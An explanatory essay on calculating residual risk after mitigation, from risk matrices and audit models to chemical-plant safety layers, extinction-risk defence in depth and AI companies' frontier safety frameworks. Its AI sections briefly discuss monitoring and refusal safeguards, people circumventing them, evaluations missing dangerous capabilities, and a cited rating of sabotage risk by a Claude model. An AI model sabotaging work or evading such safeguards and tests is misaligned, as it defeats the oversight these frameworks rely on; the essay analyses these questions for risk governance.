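# Residual risk after mitigation, and why the calculation fails for catastrophic risks

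## What residual risk is and how it is calculated

Residual risk is the risk that remains once mitigations are in place. A warehouse with sprinklers can still burn down, and a bank with fraud checks still loses some money to fraud. Companies record residual risk in their risk registers, and financial auditors plan their work around a version of it. People usually calculate it by estimating the risk that would exist without the mitigations and subtracting the amount the mitigations remove.

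The calculation works reasonably well for frequent, modest losses, if only because analysts can check the estimate against the next year's losses. Researchers disagree about using it for catastrophic risks such as a reactor meltdown or an engineered pandemic, which may happen once or never. The arithmetic is simple, and most of the disagreement is about the inputs.

### Terms

Engineers and economists often use "risk" to mean an expected value. TU Delft's *Definition of Risk* gives the common form as the probability of an undesired event multiplied by its consequences, in units such as euros per year. *Definitions and Terminology* traces the idea to a paper that Abraham De Moivre gave the Royal Society in 1711.

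Most activities can go wrong in more than one way, so the analyst breaks the risk into scenarios. A scenario is a specific course of events that leads to harm (the pump fails, the backup does not start, the cellar floods), with its own yearly frequency and its own loss. The expected loss is the sum, over all scenarios, of frequency times loss. In 1979 the US National Bureau of Standards proposed this sum for large data-processing centers, under the name Annual Loss Expectancy. Soo Hoo argues in *How Much Is Enough?* that the measure's appeal and its main drawback both come from its being a single number. A stream of small losses and one rare disaster can have the same expected loss, though an organization may tolerate the first and not survive the second.

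Inherent risk, written I, is the risk that would exist without the mitigations under assessment, so it depends on which mitigations are being assessed. *Inherently Confusing*, an article by the engineering consultancy Risktec, gives the example of a worker on scaffolding. The inherent risk is normally the risk of a fall with neither guardrail nor harness. But guardrails are standard, the available accident data may come from scaffolding that has them, and the only open decision may be whether to add a harness. It can then make sense to include the guardrail in the baseline. Usage also varies between industries. Some people use "inherent risk" for the risk with existing measures in place and "residual risk" for what remains after further improvements, while nuclear engineers tend to use "unmitigated" for the risk with no safety measures at all. Two risk registers can therefore correctly list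 different inherent risks for the same scaffold.

A mitigation is any measure meant to lower the probability or severity of a harm. Corporate manuals call it a control, and engineers call it a safeguard. Its effectiveness, written e, is the fraction of inherent risk that it removes, from 0 (useless) to 1 (perfect). The professional association ISACA says in *Quantifying the Qualitative Technology Risk Assessment* that residual risk depends on the design and effectiveness of controls relative to the particular assets and risks. A value of e therefore applies to a mitigation only with respect to a given risk. Sprinklers, for example, have a high e against fire and an e of zero against burglary.

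A risk is catastrophic because of the size of the potential loss, however unlikely the event. In 2022 Congress defined a global catastrophic risk in law as the risk of events serious enough to harm or set back human civilization worldwide. Examples in the statute include severe pandemics, nuclear war, asteroid impacts, supervolcanoes and accidents with emerging technologies. The statute limits existential risk to outcomes that would result in human extinction. Philosophers, among them Nick Bostrom, who coined the term, also apply it to the permanent loss of humanity's long-term potential. Under their definition, a collapse from which civilization never recovered would count even if people survived.

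### Subtracting scores

Many organizations put points on their risks where they lack frequencies and losses. They rate impact and likelihood on short scales, look up or multiply the ratings to get an inherent score, rate the mitigations in points as well, and subtract:

Residual score = inherent score − mitigation score

Software vendors build this subtraction into their products. In the worked example in iGrafx's *Residual risk calculation*, a current product manual, a matrix maps "high impact, medium likelihood" to 12, the one control has a rating worth 8, and the residual risk is 12 − 8 = 4. TrustArc's *Data Processing Residual Risk*, the help page of a privacy-software company, gives the same formula. TrustArc's software calculates control effectiveness by averaging questionnaire answers worth 0 to 4 points each and dividing the average by the top of the scale. The result is a fraction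 between 0 and 1, which it would be more natural to multiply by than to subtract.

The trouble shows as soon as one mitigation meets several risks. Suppose its rating is 8, and compare subtraction with a plain 40% cut:

| Inherent score | After subtracting 8 | Share of the score removed | After a 40% cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 12 | 40% | 12 |
| 10 | 2 | 80% | 6 |
| 6 | −2 | 133% | 3.6 |

The mitigation is the same in every row, but it appears twice as effective when the risk halves, and it removes more than the whole of the smallest risk. A negative risk has no meaning, so iGrafx sets negative results to zero and describes those risks as fully mitigated. Some risks in the register therefore appear to no longer exist.

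Choosing better ratings would not fix this, because the scores are usually ordinal. Like school grades, they rank things without showing how far apart they are. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) applies the classification of scales from *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (Stevens, 1946), under which addition and multiplication are undefined for ordinal values. Subtracting a control rating of 2 from a risk rating of 3 looks like valid arithmetic, but the numbers only stand for words such as "good control" and "high risk".

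When residual risk is calculated by subtraction, the ranking of risks can depend on which numbers label the levels. If low, moderate, high and extreme risk are numbered 1, 2, 3 and 4, an extreme risk with a control rated 3 scores 4 − 3 = 1, and a high risk with a control rated 1 scores 3 − 1 = 2, so the high risk looks worse. If the levels are numbered 1, 2, 4 and 8 instead, the scores become 8 − 3 = 5 and 4 − 1 = 3, and the extreme risk looks worse. Both numberings put the levels in the same order, which is all that an ordinal scale records.

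Risk matrices lose information before anyone subtracts the effect of mitigation. Krisper retells an example from the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox in which one fuel leak releases an ounce five times an hour and another releases ten pounds once a week. Under a US military standard, both arguably get the top frequency rating, but the small leak is rated negligible in severity, so the larger one gets higher priority. Yet the small leak releases 52.5 pounds a week, more than five times as much. In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, Cox (2008) observed that little research had rigorously tested whether such matrices improve decisions, despite their popularity.

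### Scaling by effectiveness

The second formula scales the inherent risk down:

R = I(1 − e)

A 1-in-100 yearly chance of a $100 million loss has an inherent risk of $1 million a year in expected losses. A mitigation that cuts this by 90% has e = 0.9, so the residual risk is $1,000,000 × (1 − 0.9) = $100,000 a year. Every quantity here has a unit, the residual risk can never be negative, and the same mitigation reduces large and small risks by the same proportion.

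The formula doesn't show whether the mitigation made the event rarer or less severe. Making it ten times rarer would leave a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of losing $100 million, while making it ten times less severe would leave a 1-in-100 chance of losing $10 million. Both come to an expected loss of $100,000 a year, but a firm with $50 million in reserves could cover only the $10 million loss. If a mitigation lowers the frequency by a fraction a and the loss by a fraction b, the residual risk is (1 − a)(1 − b) of the original.

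Changing the formula does not fix the problem with ordinal scores, though. In Crucial Exams' *ISC2 Governance, Risk and Compliance (CGRC) Practice Question*, the candidate multiplies an impact of 8 by a likelihood of 6 to get 48, then applies controls that are 75% effective. The resulting score is 12, which represents a quarter of the original risk only if the impact and likelihood scales are proportional to real losses and frequencies.

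Residual risk is harder to calculate when several mitigations act on the same risk. *The scoring of residual risk*, a guide from the risk-software company Protecht, gives the example of two controls that would reduce the likelihood by 60% and 30% on their own. If the second only stops events the first would have stopped anyway, the combined reduction is 60%. If they stop entirely different events, it is 90%. If the second stops 30% of whatever the first lets through, it is 1 − (0.4 × 0.7) = 72%. The residual risk is then 40%, 10% or 28% of the inherent risk, a fourfold range, even though each control's own rating is the same in all three cases. Protecht advises users to treat the calculated figure as a guide and check it against their judgment.

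### Auditors, oceans and rowboats

Financial auditors have used a multiplicative version for decades. Audit risk is the risk that an auditor gives an inappropriate opinion on accounts that contain a material misstatement. The standard definitions for audits of US public companies are in the PCAOB's *AS 1101* (2010), from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. Inherent risk is the susceptibility of an item in the accounts to misstatement before considering any controls. Control risk is the risk that the company's own controls fail to prevent or catch the misstatement in time, and detection risk is the risk that the auditor's procedures miss it too. The audit risk model multiplies them:

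Audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

This is R = I(1 − e) with two mitigations. A control risk of 0.30 is a control with e = 0.70.

Leslie (1984), in *An Analysis of the Audit Framework Focusing on Inherent Risk*, recounts that an earlier American standard left inherent risk out because it was considered difficult and costly to quantify. This in effect set inherent risk at 1, as if an error were certain to be present. If internal controls had a 0.30 chance of missing the error, the auditor's analytical review 0.40 and detailed tests 0.25, these multiplied together to give an audit risk of 0.03. A new standard in 1983 let auditors include inherent risk as a factor. An inherent risk of 0.25 lowers the audit risk to 0.0075, so an auditor willing to accept 0.03 could skip the detailed tests.

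Leslie thought that reduction unjustified because the product is the probability, before the audit, that an error exists and gets past every check. Once an auditor has finished and found nothing, the relevant probability is that an error exists given that none was found. This is the probability of a missed error divided by the total probability of finding nothing, whether because an error was missed or because there was none. With an inherent risk of 0.25, the result is 0.0075 / (0.0075 + 0.75), or about 0.0099, which is close to the product of 0.0075. With an inherent risk of 0.75, the product is 0.0225 and the result is 0.083, nearly four times as much. The same correction applies wherever a mitigation is a test that something has to pass. The probability that an item is flawed and passes is lower than the probability that an item which has passed is flawed, and the gap widens as flaws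 become more common.

Multiplying the factors also requires them to be independent. An older auditing text on the PCAOB's website calls them "independent risks." According to the Journal of Accountancy's *Research Summary 2* (2000), many critics held that the factors are actually dependent and that ignoring this can bias the estimate. *AS 1101* describes audit risk only as "a function of" the risk of misstatement and detection risk, and does not instruct auditors to multiply them.

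Engineers arrived at a similar idea by considering physical hazards. In *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, Kaplan and Garrick (1981) wrote a symbolic equation in which risk equals hazard divided by safeguards. In their example, the ocean is the hazard, and crossing it carries a great risk in a rowboat but a small one in the *Queen Elizabeth*. Dividing by 10 is the same as scaling with e = 0.9. Since no finite safeguard brings the quotient to zero, Kaplan and Garrick concluded that risk can be small but never nil. The software convention of displaying a zero for a "fully mitigated" risk conflicts with this. The same paper calls "probability times consequence" a misleading definition because it equates a rare disaster with a common nuisance. It proposes defining risk as a list of scenarios with their probabilities and consequences, rather than as a single number.

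### One effectiveness for many scenarios

A list of scenarios also gives the general form of the calculation. Let scenario i have yearly frequency fᵢ and loss Lᵢ, and let the mitigation remove a fraction eᵢ of that scenario's risk. Then

R = Σ fᵢ(1 − eᵢ)Lᵢ

Since the inherent risk is I = Σ fᵢLᵢ, multiplying out gives R = I − Σ eᵢfᵢLᵢ. To get back to the short formula R = I(1 − e), the single e has to be

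e = Σ eᵢfᵢLᵢ / Σ fᵢLᵢ

The mitigation's overall effectiveness is the average of its effectiveness on each scenario, weighted by that scenario's share of the expected loss. Any other average gives the wrong result unless the mitigation works equally well on every scenario or the errors happen to cancel.

The obvious alternative is to count: of all the incidents that would have happened, what fraction did the mitigation stop? That weights each scenario by how often it occurs, and for risks with a rare extreme the two weightings can be very far apart. Consider an activity with two scenarios, and a mitigation that stops 99% of the ordinary incidents and none of the extreme ones:

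| Scenario | Yearly frequency | Loss | Expected loss per year | Share stopped | Expected loss remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1 | 1 | 1 | 99% | 0.01 |
| Extreme | 0.001 | 10,000 | 10 | 0% | 10 |
| Together | 1.001 | – | 11 | – | 10.01 |

The mitigation prevents 98.9% of events (0.99 of 1.001 a year) but only 9% of expected loss (0.99 of 11 units). Using 98.9% as e in R = I(1 − e) gives a residual risk of about 0.12, when the true value is 10.01, roughly 83 times as much.

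Counting incidents can also make an effective mitigation look worthless. One that only halved the frequency of the extreme scenario would prevent 0.05% of events but 45% of expected loss.

Ordinary record-keeping encourages people to judge the mitigation by counting incidents. Without the mitigation, the activity would produce about ten ordinary incidents in ten years, with a 99% chance of no extreme ones. A reviewer with a decade of data would see a mitigation that works almost every time and no evidence to the contrary.

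Even a correctly weighted e can be wrong for another site. If the same mitigation is used where the extreme scenario is ten times rarer, the two scenarios contribute one unit each to an expected loss of 2. The mitigation still prevents none of the loss from the extreme scenario and 99% of the loss from the other, but its overall effectiveness rises from 9% to 49.5%. A published effectiveness figure is therefore usable elsewhere only if the mix of scenarios is similar there or the figure is broken down by scenario.

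### What has to be true

With the right weights, the formula is an algebraic identity, but whether its result describes a real risk depends on six assumptions.

1. The baseline is measurable. Someone can estimate I, the risk with the mitigations absent, even if nobody has ever run the activity without them.
2. Expected loss is a meaningful quantity. The sum has to settle on a value, and that value has to be a sensible guide to action. Either can fail if the losses have a fat tail, meaning that extreme values become rare so slowly that they can dominate the expected loss, or if one of the losses is human extinction.
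3. The model is sound and complete. The list contains every scenario that matters, and the frequencies come from a theory and a calculation without serious errors.
4. The effectiveness of each mitigation is known for each scenario, including those that have never happened.
5. Layers fail independently. A layer is one of several mitigations that must all fail before the harm occurs. Two layers that each fail one time in ten leave 1% of the risk if their failures are unrelated, and as much as 10% if a single cause defeats both.
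6. Coverage is full. Coverage, written c, is the share of inherent risk that arises where the mitigation is actually in force, and with partial coverage the formula becomes R = I(1 − ce). If the 90% cut in the $100 million example reached only half of the risk, the residual would be $550,000 a year instead of $100,000.

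## The case for calculating residual risk

No real reactor or chemical plant meets all six assumptions exactly. The argument for calculating anyway is that someone has to judge the remaining risk. As Kaplan and Garrick observed of ships, no finite safeguard brings a risk to zero, so anyone who lets an activity go ahead accepts whatever risk is left. A manager who approves a new chemical plant makes that judgment whether or not she puts a number on it. If she does, other people can see what she accepted and why.

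Calculating residual risk lets critics dispute specific assumptions. Suppose an analyst assumed that a relief valve fails one time in a hundred, and a critic thinks it fails one time in ten. The critic can change that input and show that the risk is ten times as high. If the analyst had only described the plant as "adequately protected", the critic would have nothing specific to dispute. A common unit also helps people decide what to fix first. If one hazard is expected to cause 0.001 deaths a year and another 0.00001, halving the first risk prevents a hundred times as many deaths as halving the second.

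*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) makes a related argument about risk tolerance, the maximum risk a company is willing to accept. A company that never states its tolerance still has one, implied by the mitigations it chooses, but outsiders will find it hard to examine. If the company states its tolerance, outsiders can examine it more easily and can tell when the company later relaxes its standards.

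The case for calculating residual risk holds even if the estimate is inaccurate, because an unstated judgment would probably have been just as wrong and harder to correct.

### Who decides what is acceptable

In the 1970s, German courts had to consider whether a state may license something that has a small probability of causing a disaster. Under the Atomic Energy Act, authorities could license a reactor only if the operator took every necessary precaution in the light of existing scientific knowledge and technology. In December 1972, they issued a first partial construction permit for a fast breeder reactor at Kalkar, in North Rhine-Westphalia. The owner of a farm within a mile of the site sued to have the license revoked. He lost in the local court, but the appeal court thought that parliament had a duty to set more concrete criteria for a technology with such grave implications, and it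 referred the question to a higher court.

The final ruling, the Federal Constitutional Court's *Kalkar Case 1* (1978), upheld the Act. The judges held that the Act did not allow any residual damage from a reactor, but did allow authorities to license one even if they could not rule out future damage with absolute certainty. The probability of an accident had to be as low as possible, and the graver the potential consequences, the lower it had to be. They also held that uncertainties beyond the threshold of practical reason are inescapable, and that all citizens have to bear them as a socially adequate burden.

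The sliding scale resembles a limit on expected loss. If a regulator capped expected deaths from any one type of accident at 0.001 a year, an accident that would kill 10 people could have a yearly probability of at most 1 in 10,000, and one that would kill 10,000 people at most 1 in 10 million. But the judges did not say how fast the acceptable probability should fall as the harm grows. A regulator who especially wanted to avoid disasters could make it fall faster than under such a cap and still comply with the ruling.

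The Federal Constitutional Court also left the assessment to the executive, on the grounds that it could adjust safety measures as knowledge changed. The judges thought that rigid rules fixed in a statute would make people less safe. Parliament would have to act again if the responsible political bodies came to see the feared dangers as having some probability. So the ruling supports the premise that someone must judge the remaining risk, and it says who, but it does not require them to calculate. (The Kalkar reactor was completed but never went online. The site is now a theme park.)

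The EU's AI Act has a similar structure. Article 9 requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to manage risk throughout each system's life. They must first eliminate or reduce risks through design, as far as is technically feasible, and then mitigate the risks they cannot eliminate. The residual risk must be "judged to be acceptable", but this phrase doesn't specify who judges or what level of risk is acceptable.

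Article 9 applies this test to each hazard and to the system as a whole. Testing the whole system matters because small risks add up. A system with twenty independent hazards, each with a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing serious harm, has about a 2% chance of causing serious harm through at least one of them.

### Layers in a chemical plant

Chemical engineers have a standard method for this kind of judgment, called layer-of-protection analysis. The analyst takes one scenario at a time, estimates how often the event that starts it will occur, and multiplies this by the probability that each layer fails when needed:

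Frequency of harm = initiating frequency × PFD₁ × PFD₂ × …

The probability of failure on demand (PFD) is the chance that safety equipment won't work when it is needed. This is the relevant measure because the equipment is idle most of the time. In R = I(1 − e), the PFD is 1 − e for a layer that reduces only frequency.

Suppose a tank of solvent overflows if its level controller fails and nobody intervenes. The plant has an alarm that alerts an operator, and an automatic valve that shuts off the inflow:

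| Event | Frequency or probability | Cumulative frequency |
|---|---|---|
| The level controller fails | 0.1 per year | 1 in 10 years |
| The operator does not respond to the alarm in time | 0.1 | 1 in 100 years |
| The automatic valve does not close | 0.01 | 1 in 10,000 years |

If the company's target for this scenario is 1 in 100,000 years, the plant misses it by a factor of ten. The engineers therefore need to add another layer with a PFD of 0.1 or lower, or cut the PFD of an existing layer by a factor of ten. The calculation lets them replace the vague question of whether the tank is safe enough with a specification for a piece of equipment.

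The inputs can be fairly reliable because companies collect failure data on components and can test their own. If a valve develops hidden faults at a rate of 0.02 a year, and engineers test it once a year and repair any fault they find, each fault lasts half a year on average before a test reveals it. The valve's probability of failure on demand (PFD) is then about 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.01. Testing it every six months would halve this to 0.005, but analysts usually work in factors of ten because the data rarely justify anything finer.

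A safeguard counts as a layer only if it can stop the event by itself, can be audited, and is independent of the initiating event and of the other layers. If the alarm on the solvent tank took its reading from the same sensor as the controller, a faulty sensor could disable both, so the analyst could not count the alarm.

### Three layers against extinction

Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020) apply the multiplicative form to a far larger risk in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*. They divide humanity's defenses into three layers. Prevention stops a catastrophe from starting, response stops it from growing into a global one, and resilience keeps a global catastrophe from killing everyone. In the case of an engineered pandemic, prevention might mean tighter laboratory security, response might mean fast vaccine production, and resilience might mean refuges where some people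 could survive. Extinction requires all three layers to fail:

P(extinction) = P(catastrophe starts) × P(it becomes global, given that it starts) × P(everyone dies, given that it is global)

Each factor after the first is conditional on the failure before it, so the equation is true by the definition of conditional probability. Layer-of-protection analysis requires the layers to be independent because engineers measure the reliability of an alarm and a valve separately and then combine the results. The conditional probabilities in this equation account for dependence between the layers, but this makes them harder to estimate.

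Suppose, for illustration, that the three probabilities over a century are 10%, 20% and 1%. Their product is 0.0002, or 1 in 5,000. Halving any one of them halves the product, to 1 in 10,000.

Improving the strongest layer can be worthwhile, contrary to the common intuition that one should always work on the weakest. In the example, resilience is the strongest layer, failing only 1% of the time. Reducing that failure probability by half a percentage point halves the risk of extinction, whereas reducing the probability that a catastrophe starts by the same amount, from 10% to 9.5%, lowers the risk by only a twentieth. The choice between layers should depend on how much it costs to remove a given fraction of each layer's failure probability. If the first improvements to each layer are the cheapest, it makes sense to spend on all three, as the paper recommends.

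Unlike most uses of the formula, the halving argument does not require knowing any of the probabilities. Nobody has good data on how often global catastrophes lead to extinction, but halving that probability halves the total risk whether the probability starts at 1% or 0.0001%. This seems to me the best case for the multiplicative form in the study of extreme risks, because it can guide spending even when the total risk is unknown.

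The argument assumes that improving one layer leaves the other factors unchanged. If better laboratory security stopped only the outbreaks that doctors could easily have contained, the remaining ones would be more likely to become global, and total risk would fall by less than half.

### Google DeepMind's four steps

AI companies have to judge the remaining risk with much less data than chemical engineers. After a summit in Seoul in 2024, twelve of them published frameworks for managing catastrophic risks from their most advanced ("frontier") models. Version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers Google DeepMind's models, uses the same order and vocabulary as the residual-risk calculation.

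The process begins with a list of risks. Google names four areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and a combined area for misaligned models and models that speed up AI research. Google defines capability thresholds for each area. At a Critical Capability Level, a model without mitigations may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. A Tracked Capability Level, new in this version, marks a lower level of risk, where the harm could be significant but not severe.

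1. **Inherent risk assessment.** Before the first external release of a new frontier model, Google tests how close it is to each threshold. The testers give the model extra tools and computing power, to approximate what users could later get out of it. Google also sets alert thresholds slightly below the critical levels, so that a model should trigger a warning before it crosses one.
2. **Mitigation.** Security mitigations keep outsiders from stealing or altering the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Deployment mitigations limit what people can do with the model, for instance by training it to refuse dangerous requests, monitoring its use and verifying who its users are.
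3. **Residual risk assessment.** Google tests the mitigated model and weighs the effectiveness of the mitigations, the likelihood and consequences of misuse, the chance that someone circumvents the safeguards, possible capability gains after the assessment, the scale of the release and the record of similar incidents. For misuse, it also considers what other companies' public models can already do. A model at a critical level needs a safety case as well, which is a structured argument that the risk is acceptable.
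4. **Acceptance.** An internal governance body decides whether the residual risk is acceptable. For deployment mitigations, the test is whether they have reduced the increase in the likelihood of harm to an acceptable level. Google may revise the assessment after release if monitoring turns up new information.

Several of these factors correspond to terms in the formula. Effectiveness is e, and the incident record provides some evidence of frequency. But Google publishes no numbers for any of them and no rule for combining them. The inherent risk assessment shows whether the model has reached a capability threshold, but does not give an expected loss.

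The deployment part of the residual risk assessment is also a condition of acceptance only in some cases:

| Result of the inherent risk assessment | External release | Internal use | Further development |
|---|---|---|---|
| No threshold reached | No | No | No |
| Misuse threshold reached | Yes | No | No |
| AI research or misalignment threshold reached | Yes | High-risk uses only | No |

High-risk internal uses include automating AI research and building Google's own security infrastructure. A model that has reached a threshold must still meet the security requirements where the table has a "No". Google currently considers background checks and access restrictions sufficient against misuse by its own staff. It can also skip the capability assessment for a small release to trusted testers if the governance body judges the residual risk acceptable. The body then judges the remaining risk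 without a full test of the initial risk.

Google acknowledges that its assessments "will often involve some level of subjective analysis", because the science is still developing. It also aims for mitigations proportionate to the risk, "balancing safety with innovation". The framework delivers part of what defenders of calculation promise, since outsiders can see which factors Google considers and ask about each one. But a critic who thinks the safeguards are ten times weaker than Google believes has no published input to change, and so cannot show what difference that would make.

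### Verbal ratings and safety margins

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, expresses its conclusions in words. Version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, released in February 2026, introduced regular Risk Reports, in which the company describes its models' capabilities, how they could cause harm and the mitigations in place, and then rates the overall risk. In an earlier pilot report, it rated the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 as very low but not completely negligible.

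A residual risk rating of "very low" is more informative than "acceptable" because it shows that some risk remains. But one reader may take "very low" to mean 1 in 100 and another 1 in a million. And since verbal ratings are ordinal, nobody can add up several "very low" risks to see whether the total is still very low.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI instead deals with the uncertainty by requiring a safety margin. Companies can sign the Code to demonstrate compliance with the AI Act's duties for the most capable models. Signatories have to define tiers of risk and leave a margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. The margin has to allow for capability gains after the assessment, tests that miss some of what a model can do, and mitigations that people circumvent. The Code requires the margin to be "appropriate" but does not prescribe a size.

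A large margin can be necessary when mitigations are highly effective, because a small error in their estimated effectiveness can mean a large error in the residual risk. Suppose a company believes that its safeguards stop 99% of harmful attempts, but the true figure could be as low as 90%. Then 10% of attempts could get through instead of 1%, so the margin would have to allow for ten times the estimated residual risk.

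### The charge of unreasonable confidence

Some of the harshest critics of these frameworks want more calculation. In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, Collman, Rogero and Brewer examined the frameworks of five companies as they stood in early 2025 and found that no company stated how much residual risk it would accept or described a process for estimating it. The essay is part of a series from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organization that warns of extinction from advanced AI, but the three writers speak only for themselves.

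Proponents of calculating residual risk argue that a company should publish estimates of the total risk it is creating, the reliability of its mitigations and the residual risk it will tolerate, and explain how it arrived at each. They accept a guess if the company labels it as one and updates it. They point out that NASA frequently publishes numerical estimates of the likelihood of catastrophic failure.

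Google uses thresholds because a model below them should lack the capabilities needed to contribute substantially to severe harm. If a model cannot help anyone build a weapon, its inherent risk by that route is close to zero, even if everything else is uncertain. Companies can also test capabilities now, whereas there is no record of AI catastrophes from which to estimate a frequency. Stelling and colleagues note that OpenAI and Meta both include measurability in their criteria for deciding which risks to track.

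Collman and colleagues have two main objections to this. The first is that a list of foreseeable risks leaves out the unforeseen ones. Anthropic's policy at the time omitted highly persuasive models on the grounds that the capability was not yet well enough understood. Collman and colleagues reply that a low risk estimate would justify the omission, but a lack of understanding does not.

Their second objection is that tests can miss dangerous capabilities. An evaluation shows the minimum a model can do, and a later user may get more out of it. Leslie's point about audits applies here. Suppose 20% of new models have reached a dangerous threshold, and the tests miss one in four of these but never flag a safe model. The chance that a model which passes is dangerous is then 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.80), or about 6%. If half of new models had reached the threshold, the chance would be 20%. Under Google's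 process, a model that passes counts as acceptable with no residual risk assessment, so this probability does not enter the final judgment. The alert thresholds make a miss less likely, but they depend on the same kind of evidence.

Google has since addressed some of the criticism. Version 3.1 has a threshold for harmful manipulation, a process for accepting or rejecting misalignment risk, and an explicit step for residual risk. It still has no numerical limit and no estimate for risks outside the four areas.

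Publishing numbers may not settle much. An honest estimate might range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 10, and a developer and a critic could each cite the end that suited them. Collman and colleagues expect honest figures to show a high baseline risk and unreliable mitigations, which would imply that companies should stop, but the developers evidently believe otherwise. Published figures would at least show whether the two sides disagree about how dangerous the models are or about how strong the safeguards are.

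### Scores against 65 criteria

In December 2025 Stelling and colleagues, who work or worked at the non-profit SaferAI, published a broader assessment. They scored all twelve companies' frameworks from 0 to 100% on 65 weighted criteria, adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%. Google DeepMind scored 20%, and Cohere came last with 8%. The median was 18%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 51%.

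The totals are low partly because the study used a standard it describes as aspirational. The scores also measure written commitments, so a company would score badly if its careful practices were undocumented and could score well even if it broke its promises. SaferAI had helped to write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third. The assessment predates version 3.1 of Google's framework and version 3 of Anthropic's policy.

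The results on residual risk are harder to attribute to a demanding standard, because they concern whether the companies supplied the basic inputs. No company scored above 10% for stating its risk tolerance as a combination of severity and probability. OpenAI defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but did not say what probability of such harm it would accept. No company scored above 10% for setting measurable targets for its deployment safeguards, such as a maximum success rate for attempts to bypass them.

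Stelling and colleagues also checked whether companies had shown that their safeguards would keep residual risk below their stated tolerance. Google DeepMind scored highest, at 50%, because it linked its security levels to specific threats. Nine of the twelve companies scored 10% or less.

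## The objection that risk without mitigation cannot be measured

Some risk managers accept that someone has to judge the remaining risk, but they would not start the calculation from inherent risk, because nobody has ever observed it. *The Inherent Risk Fallacy*, an article by the Australian consultancy Paladin Risk, uses the example of corruption among council officials who approve building projects. The assessors imagine a council with no internal controls and rate the risk as high. Then they list the controls the council actually has, lower the likelihood to "unlikely", usually without evidence, and end up with a medium risk. Because both ratings are guesses, the fall from high to medium does not show that the controls work.

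A high guess at inherent risk also makes the mitigations look better. Suppose a company judges its current risk to be $1 million a year. Its mitigations will look 50% effective if it guesses an inherent risk of $2 million, and 90% effective if it guesses $10 million. It has no records that could show which guess is right. Walter Ehrlich, writing in *Inherent Risk* for the Institute of Risk Management South Africa, suspects that some organizations report the reduction partly so that executives can congratulate themselves on it.

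Ehrlich also objects to the term "inherent risk". He thinks "inherent" should describe only dangers that no treatment can remove, such as the explosiveness of dynamite, which careful storage doesn't change. He would call the risk without controls "gross risk". The experts behind ISO 31000, the international standard for risk management, could not agree on a definition of inherent risk, so the standard has none. A new name might reduce the confusion, but it would not make the risk without controls easier to measure.

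### Which controls to imagine away

Richard Archer, a consultant at DNV, asks what "no controls" means. It could mean no checks on new recruits, no supervision by managers, or no front door. In an assessment of fire risk, it is unclear whether assessors should also assume there is no fire service. Ray Butler, a former risk adviser at Britain's Highways Agency, told Archer that people take some controls so much for granted that they struggle to picture life without them. If assessors remove every control they can think of, nearly every risk is rated high, which does not help anyone set priorities.

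Protecht's *Inherent Risk* gives much the same answer as Risktec did for scaffolding, which is to remove only the controls that the assessor has named. For intruders in an office building, those might be the guards and cameras but not the doors and windows. The assessor still has to estimate the risk without those controls, which Protecht thinks is feasible for many accidents but nearly impossible for deliberate acts. The inherent likelihood of fraud depends on how many employees are dishonest, and a company can't find that out. It can only estimate how likely a dishonest employee would be to succeed. Estimates of bioterrorism have the same gap, because the number of people who would try is largely unknown.

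Paladin Risk would replace the whole exercise with an assessment of the current risk, with existing controls in place, and another of the target risk after any improvements. Each control would have an owner and performance measures that the organization chose in advance. A lack of incidents would not count as evidence that a control works, because the organization may have been lucky.

Assessing current risk directly works well for a shop that loses $20,000 a year to theft. The owner can estimate how much a new alarm would save without estimating what thieves would take if the shop had no locks. The advantage is much smaller for catastrophic risks. Nobody has a loss record for the current risk of an engineered pandemic either, so assessing it directly only replaces two guesses with one. The remaining guess may still be easier, since the assessor can inspect existing laboratories and safeguards.

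### What happens if a mitigation is withdrawn

Defenders of inherent risk reply that the current risk doesn't show how much depends on the mitigations. Suppose two storage tanks each have an expected loss of $10,000 a year. The first contains water and has no safeguards. The second contains a toxic chemical and would have an expected loss of $1 million a year without its shutoff valve. An assessment of current risk rates the tanks equally, even though the risk from the second could rise a hundredfold if the company stops maintaining the valve.

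David Clayton, head of corporate risk management at Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, argued to Archer that managers can see from a large gap between inherent and residual risk that they depend heavily on their controls and should make sure these work. Butler added that managers need to know the inherent risk to notice when they are spending too much on controls.

Archer thinks an auditor may be able to get most of this information more directly by taking one control at a time and asking whether the risk would become high if that control failed. If so, it is a key control and deserves the most attention. This is still a counterfactual, but a much more modest one, because people have some experience with one mitigation missing, such as when a valve jams or a guard calls in sick, and almost none with all of them missing. Clayton also recommends assessing the current risk first and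 working backwards. The two sides are therefore closer than words like "fallacy" suggest, and much of their disagreement is about how many mitigations to remove at once.

### Mitigations that add risk

The formula assumes that effectiveness lies between 0 and 1, so residual risk can never exceed inherent risk. But ISO 31000 defines a control as a measure that modifies risk, and some controls increase it. Protecht gives the example of a company that hires a car for an employee. The company must pay the first $3,000 of any damage, or the first $500 if it buys extra insurance. If the chance of an accident is 1%, the insurance lowers the company's expected cost from $30 to $5. But an employee who knows about the insurance may drive less carefully. If the chance of an accident rises to 9%, the expected cost becomes $45, and the effectiveness of the insurance is −0.5.

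Protecht admits that the example is extreme. The chance of an accident would have to rise above 6% before the company was worse off, even ignoring the price of the insurance. Other drivers would be worse off well before the chance reached 6%.

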